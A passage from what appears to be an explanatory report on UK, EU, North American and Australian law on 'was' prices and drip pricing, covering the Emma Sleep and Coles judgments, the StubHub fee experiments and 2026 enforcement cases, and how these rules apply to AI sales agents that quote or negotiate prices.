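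In the other example, Emma makes no mistake. It believes that it can sell good quantities at £1,000 to people who care less about price or don't want to wait, and it does sell some. Then it decides that it would make more money by selling many more at £750. After a week, the discounted sales are so far ahead that the ratio of full-price to discounted sales is nowhere near 1:2, or even 1:4. The judge again thought that a buyer in that first week would probably feel pleased to have waited, not cheated.

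He limited both conclusions to the start of the promotion. The longer Emma advertises "£1,000 £750", and the more mattresses it sells at £750, the less realistic £1,000 becomes as a comparison. This is a problem for any seller that approves a statement once and lets an AI sales agent repeat it. "It was £1,000" could be fair on the first day and misleading in the tenth week, even though the words and the price history behind them are the same.

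### Why the seller's belief counted

Richards started from the decision facing the average mattress buyer, who replaces a mattress every seven or eight years and can usually put it off. A "was" price gives buyers a reason to buy now by suggesting that the current price is good, so they need the higher price to be realistic. The judge wrote that buyers understand that some people pay full price for reasons of their own, and are not competing to pay less than some fixed proportion of other customers.

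Sales still matter on this view. Shoppers would question whether £1,000 was a realistic price if they learned that nobody had ever paid it, and they would be keener on the discount if they learned that everybody had. They would also want to know whether Emma believed that it could make significant sales at £1,000. The judge reasoned that Emma knows the mattress market, so if it thinks a mattress will sell at £1,000, it will often be right, and if it doesn't think so, the price probably isn't realistic.

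He found some support in guidance that has no legal force. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute, a professional body for people who enforce British consumer law, tells traders to ask whether they made significant sales at the higher price *or* reasonably expected customers to buy at it. The ASA asks for significant sales or evidence that the price was realistic.

One of the ASA's rulings against Emma concerned a mattress advertised in September 2021 at £637.45, with a claimed saving of 45% from £1,159. In the 224 days from the mattress's launch to the end of the promotion, the higher price applied to all customers on only 68 days, and 17% of units sold at that price. The ASA relied on both figures when it found the advert misleading, so the ruling doesn't establish that a 17% share of sales would have been too low on its own.

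The judge decided only that the CMA's rule, because it left out the seller's belief, would sometimes condemn prices that wouldn't mislead anyone. He didn't decide whether a genuine belief always makes a reference price lawful, or whether the belief has to be reasonable, though he thought a reasonable belief would help the seller. It is also unclear what "belief" means when software sets the price.

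### What Emma admitted and what the CMA failed to prove

Emma did not win a declaration that its pricing was honest. It admitted breaking the law on reference prices in four kinds of case:

1. It showed a crossed-out price for a new mattress that it had never sold at that price and never did afterwards.
2. It crossed out a price that wasn't the one it had charged immediately before the promotion.
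3. It used a reference price while the same mattress was available for less in a bundle offer running at the same time.
4. For certain mattresses in certain periods, it made too few full-price sales to support a claim that enough customers were willing to pay that price.

The last admission came during the trial and included the Emma Premium between September 2023 and February 2024, when 0.02% of units sold at full price. That is about one in 5,000, although the judgment gives the ratio as 1:50,000. Either figure shows that full-price sales can be too low to support a reference price when the seller has no other evidence that the price was genuine.

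Emma argued that even its admitted breaches had done no collective harm, because its customers were happy with their mattresses. The judge rejected this because misleading prices had influenced large numbers of people, and satisfied customers might be less satisfied if they learned how Emma had arrived at its discounts. Excellent reviews of an AI sales agent are unlikely to be much of a defence for the seller either.

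The CMA failed to prove its wider claim that Emma's reference prices were misleading wherever nearly all sales were at a discount, or that Emma lacked a genuine belief in its prices. Richards accepted that the sales figures raised "a question mark" and that the admitted breaches could be symptoms of something broader, but he wasn't prepared to go further on the evidence he had.

He therefore refused to impose the 1:2 ratio. The admitted breach involving the Premium was so extreme that it gave him no reason to set the limit anywhere near one sale in three. With the ratio in place, Emma might also have breached the order without misleading anybody, and the penalties include fines based on turnover and criminal sanctions. Adding more exceptions wouldn't solve this, in his view, because Emma would still be at risk whenever it failed to think of one in advance or the CMA refused to agree to it.

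The judge was also concerned about the cost to Emma, which had changed its pricing in January 2025 in response to the investigation. Its ratio of discounted to undiscounted mattresses sold fell from seven to one in 2024 to one to two in the first three months of 2025. Emma estimated that its revenue in those months fell by 40% to 60%, and reported that customers were paying higher prices on average. The judge couldn't find that the new approach caused the decline, but the CMA hadn't suggested another cause and he thought the risk was real.

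These figures are a poor guide to what the CMA's rule would have cost, because Emma's overall sales had moved much further from discounting than the rule required. The rule's 1:2 ratio meant that a third of sales had to be at full price, and Emma was making two thirds of its sales without a discount. That share covers all its mattresses, so some individual models may still have fallen short, and Emma maintained that it could not meet the ratio for every model.

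### How convincing is the judgment?

The CMA's best reply is that a price almost nobody pays is not the usual price, whatever the seller believes. Someone who reads "was £1,000" probably assumes that a fair number of people paid that and, unlike the seller, can't see the sales figures.

The judge's answer works well against a ratio of 1:2, because it's hard to imagine a shopper who would be content to learn that 35% of customers paid full price but would feel deceived if it were 30%. It works less well against Emma's actual figures. A shopper who learned that only 0.37% of buyers paid full price over nine months would know something important about how the market valued the mattress. The judge considered other ratios, but thought it would be difficult to rely on a very different one because both sides had prepared their evidence for something close to 1:2. The CMA might have done better with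 a lower threshold. Emma suggested that 1:19, or 5% of sales at full price, would be more palatable, and every row in the table falls below even that.

The examples also cover much shorter promotions than the data. They show that low sales at full price can be innocent on the first day or in the first week of a discount. Emma's figures cover periods of nine and six months, long enough for it to find out whether people would pay its full prices.

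The example with the unnoticed competitor has another weakness. A comparable mattress cost £800, so a buyer who pays £750 saves £50, but the advert shows a reduction of £250. The buyers the judge had in mind had compared prices and knew this. Buyers who hadn't would be the most likely to rely on the £1,000 price, and by the time Emma advertises the discount, it knows that price was too high. The judge would reply that the law protects a reasonably careful buyer, and that he had accepted evidence that mattress buyers compare prices.

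*When does a discount become deceptive?*, an analysis by the economics consultancy Oxera, suggests that people are harder to mislead about products they buy regularly, because they have a better idea of what those products are worth. Mattresses are the opposite case, since people buy one only every seven or eight years. Oxera also notes that inflated reference prices can put honest sellers at a disadvantage, although customers may learn to distrust a shop that always seems to have a sale.

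The judgment would also be harder to apply to a fridge. Richards relied heavily on buyers' ability to wait, though he recognised that some people need a mattress urgently, such as those moving into an unfurnished home. Someone whose fridge has just broken can't wait for a discount, and they may have no time to check whether the old price was realistic, so they have to trust the seller.

The weakest part of the case is the evidence about belief. Schmoltzi believed that Emma's full prices were good value, and the judge treated this as some evidence that Emma expected to sell mattresses at those prices. But a seller can sincerely think that a mattress is worth £1,000 while knowing that hardly anyone will pay it. Schmoltzi also testified that customers had learned to expect large discounts on mattresses and would put off buying until they got one, which suggests that few would pay full price.

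The CMA was poorly placed to use this. It had chosen a court procedure without cross-examination, and it told the judge that it was making no claim about what Emma intended. No one asked Schmoltzi how many Premium mattresses he expected to sell at full price in late 2023, or what he made of the previous year's figures. Richards remarked that some limited cross-examination would have helped him. The CMA had to prove its case, so it was fair to count the missing evidence against it, but a future case with the same sales data could well end differently if the seller's forecasts were properly examined.

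Sellers now have a reason to write those forecasts down. Slaughter and May's *High Court’s Emma Sleep judgment offers insights into misleading reference prices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises businesses to keep evidence of how they set each reference price, such as competitors' prices and product costs, and of the sales they expected to make. These records would also make an AI sales agent easier to control, because the seller could stop it from mentioning any "was" price that lacked them. But a forecast is useful only if someone compares it with actual sales. If a company predicts strong full-price sales every spring but makes almost none, its records would show that its forecasts were too optimistic and perhaps made in bad faith.

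### After the judgment

The CMA immediately withdrew its mattress guidance. Slaughter and May describe the withdrawal as temporary, while the CMA considers the judgment's effect. Emma Sleep called the result a victory for evidence-based pricing over "rigid numerical thresholds" and asked for revised guidance that would apply to everyone.

The judge let the two sides try to agree on a different order, with a further hearing in the autumn if they couldn't. Emma had offered wording that would ban crossed-out prices at which it had "no reasonable expectation of achieving significant sales". There was no public sign of an order, an appeal or replacement guidance by early December 2026.

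The defeat matters less for new cases than it might seem. The CMA needed a formula because it was asking a court to control Emma's future pricing. Under the 2024 Act, it can fine a business for past conduct, and the law firm TLT points out that it can do so without specifying a ratio. It would still have to show that the particular reference price was misleading. In *Direct consumer enforcement*, a review of the CMA's first 18 months with its new powers, Cochrane (2026) warned that the CMA was using its intelligence capabilities to look for misleading discounts.

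Parliament may change the test. Business Quarter's *MPs call for fake discount ban* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee wants an explicit ban on misleading discounts before Black Friday 2027. The committee cited an estimate that misleading pricing of all kinds cost British consumers £10.6 billion in the year to May 2024.

Annual November price surveys are weaker evidence of fake discounts. The consumer organisation Which? found that, of 756 products on offer for Black Friday 2025, only 22% were cheaper then than at any other time in the period it examined. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Monday Deals Mostly Fake* (2026) covers similar studies of Amazon and Canadian retailers, whose findings Amazon disputes. These results don't show that the "was" prices were false, though they are a good reason not to rush on Black Friday. A shop can honestly reduce a mattress from £1,000 to £750 in November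 even if the mattress cost £740 for a week in March.

In August the government promised to consult on adding fake "was" prices, invented discounts and misleading recommended retail prices to the list of practices that are always unfair. Adding them would make enforcement easier, because the CMA currently has to prove with detailed evidence that a reference price misleads people, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains. Another firm, Freshfields, expects the change to be difficult to draft, because the law would have to define how well established a higher price must be before a seller can advertise a saving against it.

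## Fixed time and volume tests for discounts

The CMA could not prove what Emma believed about its prices, and a pricing algorithm cannot be questioned as a witness. Some lawmakers have avoided this problem by setting a minimum time that a price must last, or a minimum number of customers who must pay it, before a seller can advertise a saving from it. Software can check a price log against these minimums before an AI sales agent advertises a discount. But each jurisdiction measures something different, so the same discount can be legal in one place and illegal in another.

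### The EU's 30-day low

Since May 2022, Article 6a of the EU's Price Indication Directive has required sellers that announce a price reduction on goods to state the "prior price", which is the lowest price they applied during a period of at least 30 days before the reduction. The rule applies regardless of the seller's motives or sales figures.

The supermarket Aldi Süd advertised bigger discounts by measuring them from its most recent price and printing the 30-day low separately. According to Euronews (2024), its leaflets claimed a 23% cut in the price of bananas. When a German consumer organisation sued, Aldi argued that it only had to give the 30-day low for information, as the law firm Noerr's *Impact of the CJEU Ruling on Discount Advertising in Europe* explains.

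In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a seller must calculate a percentage reduction from the prior price. In Principle's *Price reductions under CJEU scrutiny* quotes the ruling, which applies the same rule to promotional statements that present a price as advantageous, such as Aldi's description of its pineapples as a "price highlight".

If Aldi had won, a shop could have sold a mattress at €750 for weeks, charged €1,000 on Monday, and advertised "25% off" on Tuesday with €750 in the small print. The ruling also matters for AI sales agents because they often use phrases like "great price". When an agent uses such a phrase to announce a reduction, the claim must be based on the lowest price in the previous 30 days.

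Member states can make exceptions, including for a sale in which the discount grows in stages. The prior price is then the price the seller charged before the first cut.

### Canada's two tests and California's three months

Under Canadian law, a seller can justify an "ordinary" price by showing either that it sold a substantial volume at that price or higher within a reasonable period (the volume test), or that it offered the product at that price in good faith for a substantial period (the time test). The statute doesn't quantify these terms, but the Competition Bureau does in *Ordinary Price Claims* (2009). For the volume test, it generally expects more than half of sales over twelve months to be at that price or higher. For the time test, it generally expects the seller to have offered that price for more than half of the previous six months. It allows shorter periods for some products.

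The time test depends on the seller's expectations as well as on how long the price was displayed, because it requires "good faith". A seller that never thought anyone would pay the higher price can't rely on having displayed it for four months.

Section 17501 of California's Business and Professions Code bars a seller from advertising a former price unless it was the "prevailing market price" within the three months immediately before the advert, or the advert states clearly, exactly and conspicuously when that price did prevail. The three-month period is fixed, but the statute sets no minimum number of days or sales for a price to count as "prevailing". If several shops sell the product, their prices may matter too.

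### How Australia arrived at twelve weeks

Australian law simply bans misleading claims about prices. The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), had told businesses that a "was" price should have applied for a "reasonable period", which varies by product. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Coles Supermarkets Australia Pty Ltd* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia decided how long that period was for packaged groceries.

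One of the products was a tin of baby formula that Coles had sold for A$18 under "Down Down", its long-running discount programme. After the supplier raised its price, Coles took the formula off the programme, charged $24 for 23 days, and then returned it to "Down Down" at $21 with a ticket saying "Was $24". Shoppers saw a $3 reduction, although the formula had cost only $18 a month earlier. The ACCC alleged that Coles had done much the same with 245 products. The trial examined 12 of them and 14 tickets.

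Coles had a much better defence than a shop that invents a "was" price. Justice O'Bryan accepted that Coles had raised its prices because of higher supplier costs, that it hadn't chosen artificially high "was" prices, and that it had sold the products in commercial volumes at those prices. The ACCC stressed that Coles had always meant the higher prices to be temporary, but he held that a temporary price isn't necessarily artificial. The only remaining problem was how briefly Coles had charged the higher prices.

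He concluded that twelve weeks immediately before the promotion would have been enough, and that 13 of the 14 tickets were misleading because the higher price had lasted for a materially shorter time. The other ticket had no "was" price. He relied on three main facts:

- Coles's prices for packaged groceries were fairly stable from month to month.
- A "Down Down" price itself had to last at least twelve weeks.
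- In January 2022, Coles's internal rules required twelve weeks at the new price before a product whose cost had risen could return to the programme.

Coles cut that last period to four weeks in March 2022 because it believed its rival Woolworths was already doing this. The judge gave the four-week rule less weight, as the product of a "race to the bottom".

Little evidence supports twelve weeks in particular. O'Bryan found that most shoppers wouldn't have consciously thought about how long the old price had lasted, and the ACCC's evidence didn't include a survey of how they would react if they were told. He acknowledged that reasonable people could choose a different period. His use of Coles's rules also gives companies a reason not to write down cautious policies, since relaxing one later gives a court evidence against them. Coles called these rules "guardrails", and a seller's written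 limits on what its AI agent may say could be used in the same way.

On 4 December 2026 the same judge ruled against Woolworths on all 12 products examined in its case. Woolworths had also relaxed its rules in 2022, before which it required eight to twelve weeks at the old price (Taylor, 2026, *Woolworths faces penalties over misleading discounts*). The court will decide penalties for both chains in 2027, with a maximum of $50 million per breach. Fels, a former ACCC chair, expects each chain to pay hundreds of millions (2026, *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next*). Neither chain had decided whether to appeal.

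The twelve-week figure from Coles isn't a general Australian rule. In a 2008 case against the jewellery chain Prouds, a judge suggested that two months at the higher price would have been enough. *A stark reminder for retailers*, by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, therefore treats twelve weeks as a useful guide.

### One mattress under every rule

Suppose a seller launches a mattress at a price of 1,000 and sells 5 over 60 days at that price. It then charges 750 for 30 days and sells 100. After that, it advertises the mattress as "was 1,000, now 700", claiming a 30% reduction.

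| Rule | What it measures | Result | Can the seller say "was 1,000"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 6a | Lowest price in the last 30 days | 750, so the reduction is 6.7% | No |
| Canada, volume test | Share of sales at 1,000 or more | 5 of 105, or 4.8% | Not on this test |
| Canada, time test | Share of time at 1,000 or more | 60 of 90 days, or 67% | Yes, if it offered the price in good faith |
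| California, section 17501 | Prevailing market price in the last three months | 1,000 was the seller's own price until 30 days ago | Probably |
| Australia, general ban | Genuine price for a reasonable period before the sale | The price just before the sale was 750 | Probably not |

This advert is probably legal in Canada, where a seller needs to pass only one test, and in California, but not in the EU or Australia. The rules differ mainly on which alternative matters to the buyer. The EU rule and the Prouds decision compare today's price with what the buyer could have paid just before the sale. Canada's time test and California's statute let the seller skip the 750 and use an older price. The volume test is based on what other customers paid, and the advert would fail it for much the same reason it would fail the 1:2 ratio that the High Court refused to impose on Emma.

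The rules agree on easier cases. If the seller had never offered the mattress at 1,000, the advert would fail all of them. If it had charged 1,000 for six months, made all its sales at that price and then cut the price to 700, the advert would pass them all.

Two of the results depend on details other than the prices. If the seller advertised 750 as a sale price and then deepened the same sale to 700, a country with the EU's exception for staged reductions could accept 1,000 as the prior price. The reduction would then be 30% instead of 6.7%. The Canadian figure of 67% assumes that the period starts when the mattress is first offered for sale. Over a full six months, 60 days is only about a third of the time, and the seller fails the test.

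Suppose the seller then raises the price back to 1,000 for 30 days, sells nothing, and runs the same advert. The 30-day low is now 1,000, so the advert satisfies Article 6a. Its result on the Canadian time test improves further, to 90 days out of 120. Its volume test result is still 4.8%, because a seller can't raise its share of full-price sales just by waiting.

Emma made only a tiny share of its sales at full price, but it would probably have had little trouble meeting Canada's time threshold, because it charged full price more than half the time in seven of the eight cases in the High Court's data. It would still have needed to show good faith.

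### What happens when the agent haggles

In the original mattress example, an AI sales agent might have bargained with one customer last week and sold the mattress for 620 while the listed price was 750. If 620 is now the lowest prior price, the seller can't advertise 700 as a reduction.

The wording of the rule partly supports that result. Article 6a refers to the lowest price "applied by the trader", and the seller did apply 620 to one person. The Dutch regulator ACM's *Guidelines regarding price indications and comparisons* use the lowest price at which a product "has been offered", and the agent did offer 620, though only to that person.

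The European Commission's 2021 guidance supports the opposite conclusion. The law firm RPC's *European Commission publishes guidance on price promotions under the Omnibus Directive* explains that the article is about announcements, so it doesn't cover specific individual price reductions. It also doesn't cover long-term arrangements that let customers systematically pay less, such as loyalty schemes. The seller therefore didn't need to state a prior price when its agent agreed to 620.

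This doesn't strictly settle whether 620 counts when the seller later announces a public sale. The better reading is that it doesn't count, because otherwise one persistent haggler could stop the seller from advertising a genuine discount to everyone else for a month, and the seller's obvious response would be to stop bargaining.

The argument that a discount is individual gets weaker as the agent gives it to more customers. The guidance treats a discount as public if it is really open to customers in general, even if they need a code to get it. If an agent offers 620 to anyone who asks twice, then 620 is a public price. The seller could use its transcripts to count how many customers asked and how many got the discount, but the guidance doesn't set the share at which an individual discount becomes a general one.

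The exemption also creates a bigger gap. If an agent tells a shopper, "I can do 700 for you, down from 1,000," and that counts as an individual reduction, Article 6a doesn't apply and the seller doesn't have to disclose the 750 price. A seller could therefore avoid the strictest fixed test in the table by moving most of its discounts from its web pages into chat. The general ban on misleading practices, which also governs personalised prices, would still apply, but an enforcer would again have to argue about what the average consumer understood.

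Canada's volume test is easier to apply to haggled prices because it counts completed sales. The deal at 620 adds one sale below 1,000, which lowers the share of full-price sales from 4.8% to 4.7%.

Australian courts have faced a similar problem with jewellery shops, which often charged less than the ticket price. In the Prouds case, the judge asked what price the shop had offered just before the sale and ignored negotiated discounts. In two later cases about the chain Zamel's, judges asked what a customer would actually have paid. Zamel's had offered nearly all of the jewellery at the crossed-out prices but had made few or no sales at or near them, so the claimed savings were misleading. O'Bryan called one of these decisions "a little difficult to reconcile" with Prouds, although the appeal court had attributed the difference to what the ACCC alleged in each case.

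The Zamel's approach suits AI agents better. If an agent gives nine out of ten customers a discount from 750, 750 is mainly an opening bid, however prominently the website displays it. The seller shouldn't later use it as a "was" price.

### Cheap checks and timing games

The best argument for fixed tests is that they are much easier to apply than case-by-case judgments. Finding the lowest price in the last 30 days takes one database query. By contrast, the ACCC sued Coles in September 2024 and won in May 2026, after a seven-day hearing and a 523-paragraph judgment about 12 products. The Woolworths judgment ran to 615 paragraphs, according to the entry for the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026).

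With a fixed test, sellers also know in advance what they have to do. The ACCC's guide had no number for Coles to follow, and the court set one three years after the promotions. A smaller shop without a compliance department might have a stronger complaint about this uncertainty than Coles, which had chosen twelve weeks itself and then abandoned it.

Retailers reply that Article 6a is unclear. Their trade association, EuroCommerce, complained in its *Recommendation about the implementation and application of recent amendments to the Price Indication Directive* (2022) that the text had caused "great confusion" and covered lawful promotions that customers understand and benefit from. EuroCommerce (2024) added that countries apply it differently. In some, showing a lower price in red is enough to indicate a reduction, while Poland requires a label with set wording when the price has changed.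 EuroCommerce has an interest in looser rules, but these differences are a practical problem for an agent that sells in several countries.

The complaint about lawful promotions is also partly right. Suppose a shop charges 1,000 for a mattress all year, sells it for 700 on one weekend in early November, and wants to repeat the offer on Black Friday. Its 30-day low is 700, so it can't announce a reduction, although a shopper who read "was 1,000" would understand the price history well enough. The shop can still charge 700, but it loses the discount claim, which may be worth a great deal if Emma's fall in revenue is any guide.

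Judges have been reluctant to impose numerical tests. The ACCC asked for an order that would have stopped Prouds from using a "was" price unless it had charged that price for the previous two months. The judge had suggested the two months himself, but he refused the order because Prouds might find other ways to avoid misleading people, such as explaining its prices in the advert.

Under a fixed test, a dishonest seller also knows exactly how long to wait before advertising a discount. In June 2018 the online retailer Kogan advertised 10% off with a checkout code, only a day after raising hundreds of prices, in many cases by at least 10%. An item that went from $100 to $110 would have cost $99 with the code, a saving of 1%. An Australian court found the promotion misleading without setting a minimum period. Kogan's prices sometimes changed daily, so a twelve-week rule would have ruled out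 most "was" prices on its site, honest or not. A rule based on the lowest price in the past 30 days works better for prices like these, because the reference price changes with them.

Coles's baby formula ticket would have failed under Article 6a, because the 30 days before the promotion included a week at $18, which made $21 an increase. If Coles had kept the price at $24 for just one more week, it could have advertised the same reduction. O'Bryan would presumably still have found that misleading, since 30 days is far short of twelve weeks. In the EU, an enforcer who wanted to stop it would have to use the general ban and prove that the discount misled the average consumer.

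## Drip pricing and the duty to show the total price first

Checking a "was" price requires the seller's price history, and sometimes evidence of what the seller believed. Comparing the first price the buyer saw with the amount they had to pay is usually enough to detect drip pricing. If they had to pay more because of an unavoidable charge, a British seller, or an American seller of concert tickets or hotel rooms, has probably broken the law.

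### What counts as a dripped fee

The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), its guidance on price transparency under the 2024 Act, gives the example of a hotel that quotes £200 for a weekend. The guest declines several pages of optional flowers and room upgrades, then learns of a "weekend surcharge" of £25 a night. The stay cost £250 from the start, so the £200 quote was wrong.

A charge is mandatory, and must be included in the price, if the buyer cannot get the product without paying it, whatever the seller calls it. A hotel can leave breakfast out of its price because guests can stay the night without eating it. A fee remains mandatory even if the buyer could avoid it by joining a paid membership scheme. A café that charges 20p for a disposable cup has to include the 20p in the price of a coffee, since nobody can realistically buy a coffee without a cup. It can then take 20p off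 for customers who bring their own.

Some sellers disclose every charge at once but leave the buyer to add them up, which the CMA calls partitioned pricing. The Act generally bans this too, because a price like "£150 plus £5 for packaging" doesn't give the total. The seller should advertise £155, and may add that this includes £5 for packaging.

Sellers can't always calculate the total in advance. For example, a shop can't price a length of rope until the customer says how many metres they want. The seller must then explain how it will work out the price, as prominently as it displays any part of the price it already knows. This exception covers only uncertainty that comes from the nature of the product. A booking fee doesn't qualify, because the seller sets the fee and could have chosen one it can calculate in advance.

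### Why late fees work

The low first price acts as an anchor and distorts comparisons. A shopper who sees one mattress at £200 and another at £215 will probably choose the first, even if it has a £25 fee and the second has none.

By the time the fee appears, the shopper has also put in some effort. The campaign group Truth in Advertising (2026) told the FTC that a food delivery app customer who has spent time choosing dishes must either accept the fee or lose that time. The time is gone either way, but starting again elsewhere would take more, and the next app may also reveal a fee late, so even a perfectly rational customer might pay.

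The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from an experiment that StubHub, an American ticket resale website, ran on several million visitors in August 2015. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results. StubHub had been showing prices with all fees included since January 2014. For the experiment, it left the fees out until checkout for a randomly chosen half of its American visitors. The fees were about 15% of the ticket price, so this group first saw a $115 ticket listed at $100.

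| Outcome | Difference when fees appeared only at checkout |
|---|---|
| Spending per visitor | +21% |
| Chance of buying anything | +14% |
| Spending per visitor who bought something | +5% |
| Chance of clicking on a ticket for details | +19% |
| Chance of buying after reaching the checkout | −45% |

The last row shows that many people noticed the fee and left. But sales still rose because many more people had reached the checkout. Buyers also chose more expensive tickets, which accounted for at least 28% of the extra revenue. A percentage fee adds more dollars to a good seat than to a bad one, so hiding it makes the good seat look like better value than it is.

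Experience gave people only limited protection. Visitors who had been to the site at least ten times still spent 15% more when the fees came late, compared with 22% more for new visitors. (This comparison is less reliable than the main results, because frequent visitors may differ from new ones in other ways.)

In a smaller experiment in 2012, StubHub randomised 99 football matches instead of visitors. People were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for a match when the price included fees from the start, though the evidence is weaker because there were so few matches (p = 0.076).

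Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema whose website held back a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. The study found no overall effect, because more people began a purchase but more of them dropped out. The cinema researchers argued that fees revealed late do little when customers can leave with one click, but that can't be the whole explanation, because leaving StubHub was just as easy. The results probably differed because most of the cinema's customers had already settled on one film, while StubHub's were choosing among many seats. A shopper who asks an AI sales agent to recommend a mattress is more like StubHub's customers.

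A laboratory experiment by Lynch and Ariely in 2000, which Blake and colleagues cite, is consistent with the StubHub results. Participants bought better wine when they saw prices only at checkout than when they saw them beside the descriptions. An AI agent could easily sell this way by discussing a product at length before mentioning its price.

After the 2015 experiment, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase across its whole site. If doing this raises a seller's revenue this much, sellers who show the total price first are at a disadvantage unless a rule binds their competitors too. According to the CMA, a 2023 British government study found that 46% of online businesses had at least one dripped fee, and estimated that such fees led consumers to spend an extra £595 million to £3.5 billion online each year.

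### The British duty

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that before April 2025, British enforcers could treat a fee disclosed late in a purchase as a misleading action or omission. They no longer need to prove that leaving the total price out of an "invitation to purchase" had any effect on buyers.

The CMA's *Final Infringement Notice* (2026) to the AA shows how little the CMA has to prove in a drip pricing case. The CMA asked whether each page was an invitation to purchase, whether it gave the total price, and whether the AA could have calculated that total. It then considered whether the AA could be excused because the page had no room for the total or because the total was already apparent from the context. Neither excuse applied, since £73 takes up no more space than £70 and the context did not make the total apparent.

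The AA first tried to fix the problem on 17 November 2025, the day the CMA opened its investigation, by mentioning its £3 booking fee on the first page. A new customer could see that ten hours of lessons cost £350 and that a £3 fee applied, but saw the £353 total only on the final page. The CMA treated this as a breach too. In early December, the AA fixed the problem for new customers by showing the full total on every page with a price.

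The CMA started its penalty calculation at 15% of the parent company's £1.45 billion UK turnover, or £217.5 million. It took off 5% for cooperation, then cut the result by about 97% because a fine of over £200 million would have been far out of proportion to the roughly £800,000 customers had paid in fees. That left £7 million, before the 40% discount for settling. The CMA noted that fines are likely to be lower in the first years of the new regime, since it can penalise only conduct after April 2025.

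The CMA rated the AA's culpability as high because the CMA had published guidance against this kind of fee before the conduct began. It made no finding that the AA had meant to break the law. A seller could therefore face a large fine for an unintended fault if its AI agent reads prices from the catalogue while a separate checkout system adds the fees.

### The American rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), which took effect on 12 May 2025, makes it illegal to offer, display or advertise any price for live-event tickets or short-term lodging without clearly disclosing the total. The total must also be more prominent than any breakdown. A resort that charges $199 a night plus a compulsory $39 resort fee has to advertise $238.

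Its definition of the total is narrower than the British one:

| Charge | UK total price | Total price under the FTC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Booking or service fee | Included | Included |
| Sales tax | Included | Seller may add it later |
| Unavoidable delivery charge | Included once the seller can calculate it | Seller may add it later, but not a handling fee |
| Genuinely optional extra | Left out | Left out |

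An American seller that adds tax or shipping later still has to disclose it, and show the final amount, before asking for payment.

FTC staff guidance, which doesn't bind the agency, treats a hotel's resort fee as mandatory if the hotel charges it to every guest but waives it for those who notice and object, because guests haven't chosen a fee they can avoid only by complaining. An AI agent that drops a service fee for customers who push back therefore can't call the fee optional for everyone else. The staff also treat a fee as mandatory if the seller adds it through a pre-ticked box.

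For other products, the FTC has to rely on section 5's general ban on deception and unfairness, which it has used against large landlords. *FTC and Colorado Secure $24 Million Settlement with Greystar*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, takes that case as a sign that the agency will pursue hidden fees wherever it finds them. Invitation Homes settled for $48 million, and the FTC has begun considering a separate rule for rental housing, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026). A rule would let the agency seek civil penalties and obtain refunds more easily. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Prioritizes Hidden Fees in Rental Housing Markets* (2026) notes that several states have also passed laws against hidden fees that apply across industries. A national seller therefore can't safely assume that only tickets and hotel rooms need a total price.

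### The cases of 2026

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic brought drip pricing cases in 2026, several involving ticket sellers. In April the American StubHub agreed to pay $10 million in refunds without admitting wrongdoing. According to Hudson Cook's *FTC Announces $10 Million Settlement with Ticket Sale Website*, the FTC had alleged that the company deliberately delayed full compliance with the new rule to gain an advantage in selling sought-after tickets. StubHub's own experiments had shown that this advantage could be large.

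StubHub UK, a separate company from StubHub, settled with the CMA in June. It had shown some customers compulsory delivery and service fees only at the final stage of checkout. It had to pay an £889,200 fine and refund more than £590,000 to 51,350 people. Its fine was about one and a half times its refunds, whereas the AA's £4.2 million fine was more than five times the £760,000 or so it refunded.

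In November the CMA (2026) provisionally found that the ticket site viagogo had added taxes and booking fees late on three of its websites. The CMA has made no final decision, and viagogo can still respond. Under the CMA's new powers, this is the first case to reach a provisional finding without the business seeking to settle, so it may lead to the first contested ruling on the total price duty.

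The travel app Hopper agreed in July to a $35 million settlement with the FTC. The agency alleged that Hopper buried fees in its purchase process, preselected an optional tip and misrepresented two of its paid services, according to *FTC Settles with Hopper Over Hidden Fee Practices* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Hopper had advertised "no hidden fees", and the FTC said that some of the practices continued after its rule came into force, according to PPC Land's *FTC fines Hopper 35 million dollars over hidden booking fees* (2026). The $35 million is for customers, and the settlement includes no civil penalty, despite the word "fines" in that title.

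The FTC acted against three more companies in the autumn. Money Talks News' *The FTC Just Went After 3 Companies for Hidden Fees* (2026) describes one fee hidden in rent, another of 99 cents on takeaway food, and a third hidden behind a pop-up. The 99-cent fee suggests that even a very small charge can lead to a federal case, just as the AA's £3 fee led to a case in Britain.

### When has an agent given a price?

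These cases all involved websites or apps, where it is easy to see which page first shows a price. In a conversation, a price can emerge gradually. A shopper might ask roughly what a mattress costs, get a range from the agent, and settle on a figure with it ten messages later.

In British law, the duty to show the total price applies from the first invitation to purchase. This is any commercial communication that indicates what a product is and what it costs, and that enables the consumer to make a decision about it. Under the CMA's guidance, it can be a communication with minimal or incomplete information that doesn't yet let the consumer buy anything, such as a poster on a train. One purchase can involve several invitations, and each must be lawful.

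Applied to an AI sales agent, the guidance seems to lead to these results:

- **A rough figure.** "That model is around £200" gives a product and a price, so the £200 has to include mandatory charges. The agent may estimate, but the estimate must be realistic.
- **A range.** "Our doubles run from £180 to £400" needs the fees in both figures. The £180 must also be a price that this shopper could pay. If they have already said they want a firm mattress and the £180 one is soft, the agent should start from the cheapest firm one.
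- **An opening offer.** "I can do £200" is the clearest case. The agent's willingness to go lower doesn't excuse it from stating what £200 would really cost.
- **An agreed figure.** "Done, £180" is a new price for the same product, so the agent must again give the total.

The duty to show the total price doesn't apply to "We have some very good deals on doubles" because the sentence contains no price, but the general ban on misleading omissions still applies.

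The FTC's rule probably leads to similar answers for a hotel room or concert ticket, because it covers "any price" that a business offers, displays or advertises. FTC staff accept a "lowest available" price if people can book at that price, but expect the seller to update the total once the customer chooses a more expensive option.

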